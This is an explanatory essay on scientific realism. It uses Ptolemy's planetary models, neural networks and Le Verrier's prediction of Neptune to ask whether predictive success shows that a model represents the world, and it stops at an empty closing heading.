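# Scientific realism and models that predict without clearly representing the world

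## What realists and anti-realists disagree about

Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about things nobody can observe. Anti-realism is any view that denies that predictive success justifies believing those claims. Both sides accept that the sciences predict a great deal, often very accurately, but they disagree about how much we can infer about the world from those predictions.

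"Observable" has a narrow meaning in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines it as what people can perceive with their unaided senses under favorable conditions, which includes planets and platypuses but not proteins and protons. Scientists tend to use the word more broadly, for anything their instruments can detect.

Most philosophers side with the realists. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, polled professional philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey Results* show that 72.35 percent of the 1,689 who answered the question on scientific realism accepted or leaned toward it, while 15.04 percent accepted or leaned toward anti-realism. However, the question did not define either label, and philosophers define realism in so many ways that the figure is only a rough guide to what the majority believes.

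### The three theses of realism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks the realist position into three commitments:

- **Metaphysical:** the world that science investigates exists independently of what anyone thinks about it.
- **Semantic:** we should read scientific claims literally. "Electrons have negative charge" is a claim about electrons, true or false, and not a roundabout way of talking about instrument readings.
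- **Epistemological:** science gives us knowledge of this world, unobservable parts included. Realists usually rest this on success: when a theory predicts well, that is good evidence that it is approximately true.

An anti-realist needs to reject only one of these theses. Idealists reject the metaphysical thesis because they hold that no world exists outside minds, but few philosophers of science are idealists. A more common objection, which descends from Kant, is that the world scientists study depends in part on the concepts they bring to it, whatever may be true of the world in itself. The historian Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists in some sense live in a different world after a scientific revolution, and later explained the remark in similar Kantian terms. The metaphysical thesis also conflicts with social constructivism, the view that social factors help determine what counts as a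 fact.

Traditional instrumentalists reject the semantic thesis. They hold that theories and models are tools for prediction that need not be taken as descriptions of the world. This view is as old as modern science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* recounts that Cardinal Bellarmine treated Copernicus's sun-centered astronomy as a useful instrument. Galileo took it to mean that the planets really orbit the sun.

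The idea came back in the late nineteenth century because physicists, who had hoped to explain everything by atoms moving under forces, could not find a consistent model of the atom. The light that gases emit seemed to require atoms that vibrate, while the heat that gases absorb seemed to require rigid ones. Ernst Mach concluded that science aims at economy of thought and that its theories have no literal significance. Pierre Duhem wanted physics to classify phenomena mathematically and stop looking for their causes, although he also thought that a good classification would reflect some hidden order.

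The logical positivists, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1910s and 1920s, tried to turn this attitude into a theory of meaning. They held that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it. This works well enough for "this is blue" but badly for "this is an electron", because nobody can point to an electron. So they tried to define such words in terms of observable things. "Electron" might mean, say, a white streak in a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails. But physicists mean more by "electron" than any finite list of observations can capture. Rudolf Carnap worked on increasingly elaborate repairs to the theory from the 1930s to the 1950s and settled for a less ambitious account. By then, Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, had persuaded most people that atoms exist.

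Philosophers now often use "instrumentalism" more loosely, to mean using theories to predict while withholding belief in their claims about unobservables. Such instrumentalists can read theories as literally as realists do, and reject only the epistemological thesis. Constructive empiricists also reject only that thesis, and require only that a theory be right about everything observable. Most of the current dispute is about the epistemological thesis.

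Realists defend their view by saying that the reasoning behind it is ordinary. Lyons's *Scientific Realism* takes an example from the anti-realist Bas van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet at midnight, notices that the cheese has gone, and infers that a mouse has moved in. Realists say that physicists infer electrons in the same way, from the behavior of their instruments. It is an open question whether an inference that works for mice also works for things that nobody could ever see.

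Realists also limit their claim. They generally admit that any given theory might be badly wrong, and they reserve their confidence for mature theories that weren't devised just to fit known facts. Many believe only certain parts of a theory, such as those that produced its successes. Realists say "approximately true" because they expect even the best theories to be false in some details.

Nobody has a satisfactory definition of "approximately true". Karl Popper tried to measure closeness to the truth by comparing the true and false consequences of two theories. David Miller and Pavel Tichý showed in 1974 that, by this measure, a false theory is never closer to the truth than any rival, so the measure cannot rank two false theories. In practice, realists often rely on examples. The equations of relativity turn into the corresponding equations of classical physics as velocities approach zero,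 so it seems fair to say that classical physics was approximately true of slow-moving objects.

Two arguments have dominated the debate over the epistemological thesis. One is the no-miracles argument. Realists argue that if our best theories were far from the truth, their accurate predictions would be a miracle, but if the theories are approximately true, we should expect them to predict well. In a widely quoted line, Hilary Putnam called realism the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

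Anti-realists appeal to the pessimistic induction, an argument from the history of science. Many past theories predicted successfully but turned out to be false, sometimes because the things they described do not exist. Anti-realists infer that present theories will probably turn out to be false too, so their success is poor evidence that they are true.

### Models and their targets

Both arguments are about theories, but scientists spend much of their time working with models. A model is a physical object, a set of equations, a computer program or anything else that scientists study to learn about some other part of the world, called the model's target system. Standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the billiard-ball model of a gas, the Lotka–Volterra equations for predator and prey populations, and the scale model of a bridge.

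A prediction is a claim about the target that someone derives from a model or theory and can check. It need not be about the future. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, counts any inference from the observed to the unobserved as a prediction, whichever came first.

Even a scale model needs interpretation. Engineers who pull a 1:100 model of a ship through water to learn what resistance the real ship will meet cannot just multiply the model's resistance by a hundred, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear, and someone has to work it out first. Other models are deliberately false. Physicists treat planets as perfect spheres and ice as frictionless because the truth would make the mathematics unmanageable. One therefore has to ask in which respects a model is supposed to match its target and whether it does, since it is seldom useful to ask whether the model is true.

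A more basic question is what makes a model a model *of* something. Philosophers call this relation scientific representation, and it lets people reason from the model to its target. An account of representation has to allow for inaccurate models, because J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was wrong but still represented the atom.

Substantive accounts explain representation by a definite relation between model and target. Similarity is the obvious candidate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) collects the objections to it. Any two things are similar in some respect. Similarity is also symmetric, while representation need not be. A photograph of a wing represents the wing, but the wing doesn't represent the photograph, even though each resembles the other. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The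 trail is not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and didn't mean to depict him.

A more precise version replaces similarity with shared structure. Treat the model as a set of objects *U* with certain relations among them, and the target as another set *U′* with relations of its own. The two have the same structure (they are isomorphic) if some function *f* pairs each object in *U* with exactly one in *U′*, leaving none over, so that a relation holds between *a* and *b* in the model exactly when the corresponding relation holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) in the target. This explains how mathematics can be about physical things, because a result about one structure carries over to the other. But different systems can share a structure, as a swinging pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit do, so structure alone cannot determine which of them a set of equations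 describes. Requiring exactly the same structure also fails to allow for mistakes like Thomson's, because a model that got its target's structure wrong would not count as representing it at all.

The usual way to allow for misrepresentation is to include the model's user in the account. A scientist picks a target and hypothesizes that the model resembles it in certain respects, for a certain purpose. Because this hypothesis can be false, the model can misrepresent its target. The drawback is that the scientist's intention, rather than the resemblance, now makes the model a representation, and the resemblance only determines whether it is accurate.

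Other substantive accounts start from denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen argue that representation requires nothing more, so a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Critics reply that nobody will learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker. Roman Frigg and James Nguyen therefore add further conditions, illustrated by the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a system of pipes and tanks that models an economy. The machine denotes an economy. An interpretation pairs its hydraulic properties with economic ones, so that a liter of water stands for a certain amount of money. Under that interpretation, the flow of water displays economic properties. A key translates these into properties that a real economy might have, and the user ascribes the translated properties to the economy the machine denotes, rightly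 or wrongly.

Deflationary accounts tie representation only to the inferences that people can justifiably draw from a model to its target, not to a special relation between the two. Mauricio Suárez offers two necessary conditions: the model must point toward its target, and it must allow people to draw conclusions about the target. He declines on principle to explain either condition in deeper terms. Gabriele Contessa finds this unsatisfying because it leaves the source of the inferences a mystery.

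Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord give conditions for justifying an inference from a model to its target. Scientists must derive the conclusion from the model, interpret the model's elements in light of what they know about the target, and supply the model's values by measurement. The conclusion must also answer a relevant question about the target and must not be defeated by anything else they know.

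The choice between these accounts matters for realism. If an accurate model is one that resembles its target in specified ways, then calling a model accurate implies something about how the target is built. On a deflationary account, a model can represent its target and support good inferences about it without resembling it part by part.

### Prediction without explanation

A sharp drop in a barometer's reading is a good predictor of a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm because it doesn't cause it. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both, so forcing the needle down by hand would lower the reading without changing the weather. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, to explain an event is, very roughly, to identify its cause.

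Carl Hempel's theory of explanation, the most influential of the twentieth century, held that to explain an event is to derive it from laws of nature and particular circumstances, and so to show that it was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of Mars, whose future position follows from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. But a barometer reading can also lead us to expect a storm, because the two are regularly linked, and the reading does not explain the storm.

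Salmon sharpens the point with the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which links the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas to the amount of it. Someone inflates an air mattress. From the pressure, volume and temperature afterward we can calculate *n*, the amount of air that went in, but those later readings do not explain why that much air went in. The equation works in every direction and causes do not. Salmon's historical example is the tides. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides keep step with the position and phase of the moon, and they rightly thought that they did not understand why. Their rule was what philosophers call a phenomenological model, one that predicts a phenomenon without describing what produces it. (A mechanistic model, by contrast, has parts that correspond to the things that do the producing.)

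An event can also be explained even if nobody could have predicted it. Salmon discusses soldiers who watched an American atomic bomb test at close range in 1957. Their chance of leukemia was far below one in a hundred, so nobody could have predicted that a given soldier would get it. But the chance was still much higher than in the general population, and Salmon holds that if one of them did get leukemia, the exposure could explain it.

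A barometer predicts storms because it responds to air pressure, which is connected with storms. A realist can therefore fairly say that reliable prediction needs some connection with the world. But that connection can be slight. Someone who knew only the barometer's record of success could not tell whether it measured a cause of storms, produced them, or merely changed along with them.

### Neural networks, and a second sense of "representation"

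Artificial neural networks raise the same problem on a larger scale. A neural network consists of simple connected units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable connection strengths, or weights, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights typically start out random, so the first outputs are useless. In the most common kind of training, engineers feed the network examples for which they know the right answer, and a program measures the error *L* between the output and that answer. For each weight *w*, the program calculates how *L* would change if *w* changed slightly, then takes a small step to reduce the error by replacing *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* sets the size of the step. Over many repetitions the errors shrink, without anyone having written down a rule for the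 task. However, a large network can come close to memorizing its training examples, so a low error on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Engineers therefore set some examples aside, called held-out data, and never use them to adjust the weights. A network that does well on these has learned something that applies to new cases. But the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so the network can still fail when conditions change.

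People who work with networks also use the word "representation", but in a different sense. In the sense discussed so far, a whole model represents a target for the people who use it, as the Phillips–Newlyn machine represents an economy for economists. An internal representation is a pattern of activity inside a brain or network that carries information about something and that the brain or network itself uses. For example, training may shape the layers of a network that sorts photographs of cats and dogs so that, near the output, cat pictures produce one range of activity patterns and dog pictures another. The last layer could then use the clean boundary between them to give its answer. Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, points out that the network, not the human inquirer, uses such representations.

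The two senses are easy to confuse. Researchers can look for internal representations with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity from a network's activity, and they sometimes find that a network carries and uses information about a real feature of the world. Kieval takes such a finding to be primarily about the network. It does not necessarily give scientists a model whose parts they can interpret and reason with to understand the target.

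Philosophers disagree about whether trained networks are scientific representations of anything. Emily Sullivan has argued that they represent in much the same way as highly simplified toy models, which also bear little resemblance to their targets. Kieval disagrees, at least about general-purpose networks that researchers apply to a scientific problem with little theory of the subject built in. Substantive accounts of representation require someone to map parts of the model onto features of the target, but researchers using such a network only run the calculation and read off the answer. Deflationary accounts are easier to satisfy, but if a correct output is enough to support an inference, almost any predictor will count as a representation, and calling something one tells us little. Kieval proposes looking at the network's design instead. When researchers build background knowledge of the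 target into the architecture, they have some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think that what the network learns tracks real structure in the target.

That seems right, though it relies heavily on how well the designers understood their subject beforehand. Kieval also sets aside, as a special case, networks used to model the mind and brain. For these networks, the comparison includes their internal activity. Researchers have found substantial correspondences between the successive layers of image-recognition networks and the stages of visual processing in the primate brain.

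## Ptolemy's planetary models: good predictions from a false picture

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century AD, predicted the positions of the planets with a model in which they go around the Earth. His treatise, the *Almagest*, remained the basis of mathematical astronomy for about 1,400 years. Scientific realists have to explain how a model that was so wrong about the solar system could predict so well.

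The planets were hard to predict because they sometimes reverse direction. Mars normally drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years and seven weeks it moves westward for some weeks before turning east again. This reversal, called retrograde motion, happens around opposition, when Mars stands opposite the Sun in the sky.

### Circles on circles

In Ptolemy's model, a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, while the center of the epicycle moves in the same direction around a larger circle, the deferent. When Mars is on the outer side of its epicycle, the two motions add up and Mars appears to move quickly eastward. On the inner side, the epicycle carries Mars backward, and if this motion is faster than the motion along the deferent, people on Earth see Mars reverse direction.

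Ptolemy's numbers make Mars appear to move westward when it is closest to the Earth. According to *The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter of *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, he gave Mars an epicycle of radius 39.5 on a deferent of radius 60. The center of the epicycle goes around the deferent in 687 days, or 0.524 degrees a day. The line from that center to Mars turns once a year, or 0.986 degrees a day. Suppose for now that the Earth is at the center of the deferent. When Mars is on the inner side of the epicycle, the deferent carries it forward at 60 × 0.524 = 31.4 and the epicycle carries it backward at 39.5 × 0.986 = 38.9, so its net backward speed is 7.5. Mars is then 60 − 39.5 = 20.5 units from the Earth, so it appears to move westward at 7.5/20.5, or about 0.37 degrees a day. On the outer side, it appears to move eastward at about 0.71 degrees a day.

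This simple version makes every retrograde loop the same size and spaces the loops evenly, but the real loops vary. Ptolemy therefore moved the Earth away from the center of the deferent, by 6 units for Mars. He also added a third point, the equant, 6 units from the center on the other side. Seen from the equant, the center of the epicycle sweeps out equal angles in equal times, so it travels faster where the deferent is closer to the Earth. Copernicus and many others disliked the equant because it broke the ancient rule that heavenly bodies move uniformly around the centers of their circles.

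### Why the model works

Suppose first that the planets circle the Sun at constant speeds. Let **r**<sub>M</sub> be the arrow from the Sun to Mars and **r**<sub>E</sub> the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. The arrow from the Earth to Mars is then the difference between them:

**r**<sub>M</sub> − **r**<sub>E</sub> = *a*<sub>M</sub>(cos *ω*<sub>M</sub>*t*, sin *ω*<sub>M</sub>*t*) − *a*<sub>E</sub>(cos *ω*<sub>E</sub>*t*, sin *ω*<sub>E</sub>*t*)

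Here *a* is the radius of each orbit and *ω* its angular speed. The first term describes a circle the size of Mars's orbit, completed in 687 days, and the second describes a circle the size of the Earth's orbit, completed in a year. Adding the terms makes the center of the second circle move around the first, so Mars's orbit is the deferent and the Earth's orbit is the epicycle. Rushkin (2015), in *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion*, points out that for Mercury and Venus the roles are reversed, because their orbits are smaller than the Earth's and Greek astronomers always took the larger circle as the deferent.

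If this is right, the ratio of Ptolemy's two circles for Mars should equal the ratio of the Earth's orbit to Mars's. His ratio is 39.5/60 = 0.658. The radius of Mars's orbit is 1.524 times that of the Earth's, which gives 1/1.524 = 0.656. Ptolemy believed that the Earth had no orbit, but he had in effect measured its size relative to Mars's orbit with an error of about a third of one percent.

The equant works for a different reason. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A planet therefore moves faster when it is nearer the Sun. Seen from the other, empty focus, its angular speed is almost constant, so that focus behaves much like an equant. Using circles adds little error because the ellipses are nearly round. *A Modern Almagest*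 explains that the flattening depends on the square of the eccentricity *e*, while the Sun's distance from the center depends on *e* itself. For Mars, *e* is about 0.09, so the orbit is less than half a percent narrower than it is long, but the Sun is off center by 9 percent of the radius.

Rushkin shows that Ptolemy's version of Mars's motion around the Sun agrees with Kepler's except for terms in *e*² and higher powers. The main remaining term is at most *e*²/4, which for Mars is about 8 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). Ptolemy could have removed this error by dividing the distance from the Earth to the equant in the ratio 5 to 3 instead of equally.

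Lyra (2020), in *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law*, rebuilt a Sun-centered version of Ptolemy's model in stages and compared each stage with the real positions of Mars. With a circle centered on the Sun, the errors reached 30 degrees. Moving the circle off center cut them to 15 degrees, and adding an equant cut them to half a degree. The observations available to Ptolemy were accurate to about a degree at best, so he couldn't have noticed the remaining error.

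The tables that astronomers used in practice could be much less accurate. In August 1593, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe found that tables based on Ptolemy's system put Mars more than 5 degrees too far east, while tables based on Copernicus's put it 4 degrees too far west (Gingerich 2011, *The great Martian catastrophe and how Kepler fixed it*). Putting the Sun at the center had not made the predictions reliable. Historians disagree about how much of the error came from the geometry and how much from poor parameter values.

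### Fitting any path with enough circles

Epicycles also have a mathematical advantage that has nothing to do with the planets. Write a planet's position as a complex number *z* = *x* + *iy*, and suppose that it repeats its path every *T* days. Then, by a theorem that goes back to Joseph Fourier,

*z*(*t*) = Σ *c*<sub>k</sub> *e*<sup>2π*ikt*/*T*</sup>

where *k* runs over the whole numbers, positive and negative. (The *e* in this formula is the base of natural logarithms.) Each term describes a point going around a circle of radius |*c*<sub>k</sub>| at constant speed, and adding a term amounts to adding an epicycle. With enough circles, one can come as close as one likes to practically any closed path, including a square or the outline of a face.

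That flexibility makes a good fit weak evidence for the model. If a method could have fitted any path Mars might have taken, its success with the actual path is no reason to think that Mars moves on circles.

Ptolemy gave Mars one epicycle, tied its motion to the Sun's, and placed the equant by a fixed rule, rather than adding circles until the errors went away. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Ptolemy* (2008) describes how he worked out the off-center distance and its direction from three observed oppositions. A model with so few adjustable numbers could easily have failed on later positions of Mars. Such a model, with its numbers filled in, was easier to refute than the general policy of explaining the planets with epicycles, which was very hard to refute. The later positions were therefore a real but limited test, much like a neural network's held-out data.

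### Underdetermination

Ptolemy's success did not rule out rival systems. Copernicus had the planets orbit the Sun, while Tycho had them orbit the Sun as the Sun orbited a stationary Earth. With suitable parameters, all three systems predict nearly the same positions in the sky. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well.

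Underdetermination can be temporary. Gingerich recounts Tycho's attempt to test Ptolemy's system by measuring the distance to Mars. On the accepted Ptolemaic scheme, Mars never comes closer to the Earth than the Sun does, but in the Copernican and Tychonic systems it comes to about half the Sun's distance. Tycho planned to observe Mars soon after sunset and again before sunrise. Between the two observations his viewpoint would shift by thousands of kilometers relative to Mars, and the nearer Mars was, the more it should appear to move against the stars. In 1587 he thought he had detected the larger shift, but it came from an error in his table for correcting the bending of light by the atmosphere. The real shift was too small to measure without a telescope because the solar system was 20 times larger than anyone thought. Galileo's telescope later showed Venus going through a full set of phases,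 which is impossible if Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not Tycho's.

Some underdetermination seems permanent. Bas van Fraassen's example is Newton's mechanics, in which the solar system as a whole has some absolute velocity through space. Any constant value for that velocity leads to the same observable motions, so we could never determine the correct value by observation. A realist can reply that we need only give up absolute velocity and can still believe in masses and forces.

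When rival theories fit the observations equally well, realists often appeal to explanation. In Ptolemy's system, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each move so that the line from the center of the epicycle to the planet stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the (average) Sun. Nothing in the system explains why. In a Sun-centered system the lines have to be parallel, because each of these epicycles is a copy of the Earth's orbit. According to Rushkin, this led Copernicus to his theory. Kepler found several oval curves that matched the observations as well as the ellipse did, and his correspondent David Fabricius matched the observations with a set of circles. Kepler chose the ellipse because it allowed a physical explanation in which the Sun drives the planets. He was right about the ellipse, although the physics he based it on was badly mistaken.

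### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen agrees that explanatory power is a good reason to work with a theory but denies that it is a reason to believe the theory. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he defended constructive empiricism, the view that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it says about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody ever observes. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to use it, for example to explain things and plan research. Believing what it says about unobservable things is optional.

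Ptolemy's model is false, and by van Fraassen's definition it isn't empirically adequate either, though it may appear to be. He counts the moons of Jupiter as observable because astronauts could see them from close up. By the same standard, Mars's orbit around the Sun is observable, because someone far above the solar system could watch it and see that Ptolemy was wrong.

Díez, Recio and Carman (2022), in *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?*, instead classify the planets' real paths as unobservable. They compare the case to weighing two objects on a balance, where we see one pan go down but do not literally see that one object is heavier.

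Such disagreements suggest the main objection to constructive empiricism, that the line between observable and unobservable is arbitrary. Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that looking through air, a window, glasses, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one forms a continuous series, with no obvious place to stop saying that we observe things. Van Fraassen replies that this shows only that "observable" is vague. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but some people are clearly bald. Likewise, a planet is clearly observable and an electron clearly isn't.

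I think that reply succeeds as far as it goes, but critics can accept that the line exists and still ask why our beliefs should depend on it.

Paul Churchland pointed out that we may be unable to perceive things because they are too far away, existed too long ago or are too small. Van Fraassen lets us believe a good theory's claims about distant or past things but not about tiny ones, even if nobody has perceived any of them. In 1600, the evidence about the distance to Mars was as indirect as the evidence about electrons is now, and nobody could travel there to check.

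Van Fraassen answers that believing a theory to be empirically adequate already goes beyond the evidence, but experience could at least show that belief to be wrong. Believing that the theory is also true adds no further test. This explains why someone might reasonably believe only the theory's claims about observable things, but it does not show that realists are unreasonable to believe more, and van Fraassen does not say that they are.

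### What Ptolemy got right

Realists have usually set Ptolemy's astronomy aside. They rest the no-miracles argument on novel predictions, meaning correct consequences of a theory that were not used in building it, and Ptolemy built his models to fit motions that astronomers already knew. *The Ptolemaic universe*, for example, calls the theory ad hoc because it explains only the phenomena built into it.

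Carman and Díez (2015) argue in *Did Ptolemy make novel predictions?* that Ptolemy's astronomy made several successful novel predictions from hypotheses that later theories do not seem to have kept, even approximately. If they are right, realists can no longer dismiss the case as accommodation, where a model fits only the facts it was built to fit.

One of Carman and Díez's examples is the brightness of Mars. The shape of a retrograde loop fits a planet that goes around its epicycle in either direction, so Ptolemy used changes in speed to choose the direction. That choice implies that Mars is closest to the Earth in the middle of its retrograde motion, so it should look brightest then, and it does. They argue from historical records that nobody used this fact to build the model.

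Díez and colleagues add that the model predicts differences in brightness between oppositions, because the deferent is off center. They say Ptolemy could not have used these differences because they are invisible to the naked eye. The claim that they are invisible seems wrong, since Mars is roughly four times brighter at its best oppositions than at its worst. The case for novelty therefore depends on historical evidence about what Ptolemy used.

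A realist can accept the prediction and say that Ptolemy got the relevant part right, which here would be the motion of Mars relative to the Earth. This is selective realism, the view that we should believe only the parts of a theory that are responsible for its success.

Díez and colleagues test this idea by turning Kepler's system into Ptolemy's step by step. They replace the area law with an equant and the ellipses with circles, then hold the Earth still instead of the Sun, regroup the motions into a deferent and an epicycle, and simplify the epicycle. The smaller geometrical changes affect the predicted positions, but the biggest changes to the picture of the world, in what stands still and what goes around what, do not. This explains Ptolemy's success in detail, but they deny that it vindicates realism, because being able to translate one theory into another does not show that the two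 theories share any claims about the world. They imagine an astronomer who believes that a force shaped like a Fourier series drives the planets. One could convert that theory into Kepler's too, but it would still be false.

They also reject the appeal to relative motion. They argue that the observations determine the planets' relative positions, so any later theory that fits the observations must keep those positions, and their survival is no evidence for realism. But this overlooks the difference between directions and distances. Ptolemy measured only directions, which are compatible with many different distances, as the dispute over how close Mars comes to the Earth shows. The claim about how Mars's distance changes went beyond those measurements, and the planet's brightness provided a test of it.

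A realist could have picked out this part of the theory without hindsight. Apollonius of Perga had proved by about 200 BC that an epicycle and an off-center circle can produce the same motion. Ancient astronomers could therefore know that their predictions depended on the motion and not on the particular circles used to produce it. Anti-realists can still say, following van Fraassen, that astronomers kept the model because it worked and discarded others that didn't.

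The realist's defense saves only a small part of what Ptolemy believed. In the later *Planetary Hypotheses*, he assumed that his mechanisms really exist in the heavens and packed them into nested spheres. This put the stars 20,000 Earth radii away, which is less than the actual distance to the Sun.

Ptolemy's model of the Moon predicted its position in the sky very well but greatly exaggerated how much its distance varies. It implied that the Moon is almost twice as far away at some times as at others, so its apparent width should nearly double. The width actually varies by about 14 percent. The mechanism that pulled the Moon closer corresponded to nothing real, unlike the epicycle in his Mars model, which corresponded to the Earth's orbit. The accuracy of the predicted positions gave Ptolemy no way to detect this difference.

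## The discovery of Neptune and the no-miracles argument

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to predict the position of a planet that nobody knew existed, and an observer in Berlin found it on the day he received the prediction. Ptolemy, by contrast, had mostly predicted the positions of lights that astronomers had watched for centuries. Realists have successes like Le Verrier's in mind when they make the no-miracles argument.

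### An unseen planet

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers learned that earlier observers had recorded it 17 times, beginning in 1690, and had taken it for a star. No single orbit fitted both the old positions and the new ones. Even with the pull of Jupiter and Saturn included, Uranus strayed from its calculated path by 50 to 100 arcseconds, according to Krajnović (2016), in *The contrivance of Neptune*. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.)

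Some astronomers blamed the old observations of Uranus, but the new ones soon disagreed with the tables too. Others proposed a collision with a comet, a resisting medium or a massive moon, but none of these fitted the data. The remaining options were that Newton's law failed so far from the Sun or that another planet was pulling on Uranus. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes Le Verrier as saying that changing the law was a last resort. Le Verrier wrote that people had blamed gravity for anomalies before, and closer study had always proved them wrong.

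Astronomers usually calculated how planets disturb one another from their known masses and orbits, but Le Verrier had to work backward from the disturbance of Uranus to an unseen planet. Uranus moves faster than any planet farther from the Sun, so it catches up with the outer planet and passes it. The outer planet pulls Uranus forward before the pass and backward afterward. The timing of this change shows roughly in which direction the outer planet lies. Its distance is harder to determine, because a heavy planet far away can have much the same effect as a lighter one nearby. Le Verrier also had to work out the orbit Uranus would have followed without the outer planet's pull, which nobody had observed.

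He started by assuming that the planet moved in the same plane as the Earth and was twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. The distance came from the Titius–Bode rule, *a* = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>, where *a* is a planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun) and *n* is 0 for Venus and goes up by one for each planet after it. The rule had no basis in physics, but it had worked for Uranus, where *n* = 6 gives 19.6 and the true value is 19.2. For the next planet it gives 38.8.

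Le Verrier then refined the orbit, and on August 31, 1846 he announced that the planet's mean distance from the Sun was 36.15 AU, with limits of 35.04 and 37.90. Including this planet reduced the errors in Uranus's predicted positions to a few arcseconds, and he thought that this alone should convince people his theory was true. French observatories showed little interest in searching for the planet, so he wrote to Johann Galle in Berlin. The letter arrived on September 23. That night Galle called out the positions of stars while a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, checked them against a new chart, until they found one that was not on the chart. By the next night it had moved. Laskar puts Neptune 52 arcminutes from the predicted place, less than twice the apparent width of the Moon.

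The rest of the prediction was much less accurate. Krajnović compares the orbits, and *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), which makes the case for yet another unseen planet, gives the masses:

| | Le Verrier's planet | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
| Time to circle the Sun (years) | 217 | 165 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earths) | 36 | 17 |

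Le Verrier's predicted mean distance for Neptune was 20 percent too large, and the true distance was far outside his limits. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce declared that Neptune was not the planet Le Verrier had calculated and that Galle had found it by "a happy accident".

Peirce had a point, but Le Verrier's errors partly offset one another. Le Verrier's predicted orbit was elongated, and its near end lay close to Neptune's true path in the years that mattered, so it put the planet at about 33 AU in 1846. He also made the planet too heavy, which helped offset its being too far away. Peirce later calculated Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton and agreed that Neptune could account for the motion of Uranus.

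A random guess along the planets' common path would come within 52 arcminutes of Neptune about once in 200 tries, so Le Verrier was clearly not just guessing. But he was lucky to come so close. In June he had put his uncertainty at about 10 degrees, and John Couch Adams, whose similar calculations in Cambridge gave several positions, had results up to 20 degrees apart. It seems fair to credit the method with finding the right region of the sky and luck with the last few degrees.

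### The planet that wasn't there

Le Verrier next returned to Mercury, whose motion he already understood very well. His tables had predicted one stage of its passage across the Sun in May 1845 to within 18 seconds. But a small discrepancy remained. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The other planets account for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century, and the perihelion moves about 43 arcseconds more than that. (Le Verrier's own figure was 38.)

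Le Verrier reasoned as he had about Uranus, keeping Newton's law and proposing an unseen planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. In 1859 an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, announced that he had seen such a planet, and the press called it Vulcan. Nobody confirmed the sighting, and Vulcan does not exist.

Mercury's motion required a new theory of gravity, which Albert Einstein supplied in 1915. In general relativity, a planet's perihelion advances on each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

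6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)]

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* the planet's mean distance and *e* its eccentricity. For Mercury this is about 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds.

Newton's law was slightly wrong for both Uranus and Mercury, but at the distance of Uranus the error was far too small to notice. Le Verrier could not have learned from the anomalies alone which one required a new planet and which a new law. He proposed Neptune for Uranus and Vulcan for Mercury, each to fit an anomaly he already knew about, so the fit was accommodation in both cases. Frost-Arnold, in *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism*, points out that astronomers accepted Neptune only after someone had seen it through a telescope. That observation was evidence independent of Uranus, and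 no independent evidence was ever found for Vulcan.

A constructive empiricist can accept the discovery of Neptune, because a planet is observable. Realists and constructive empiricists disagree about whether the discovery was also a reason to believe in the gravitational force that Newton's theory describes. Johann Encke, the director of the Berlin Observatory, thought it was the most brilliant proof of universal attraction imaginable. But general relativity explains the planets' motions by the curvature of spacetime, without Newton's force.

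### What makes a prediction novel

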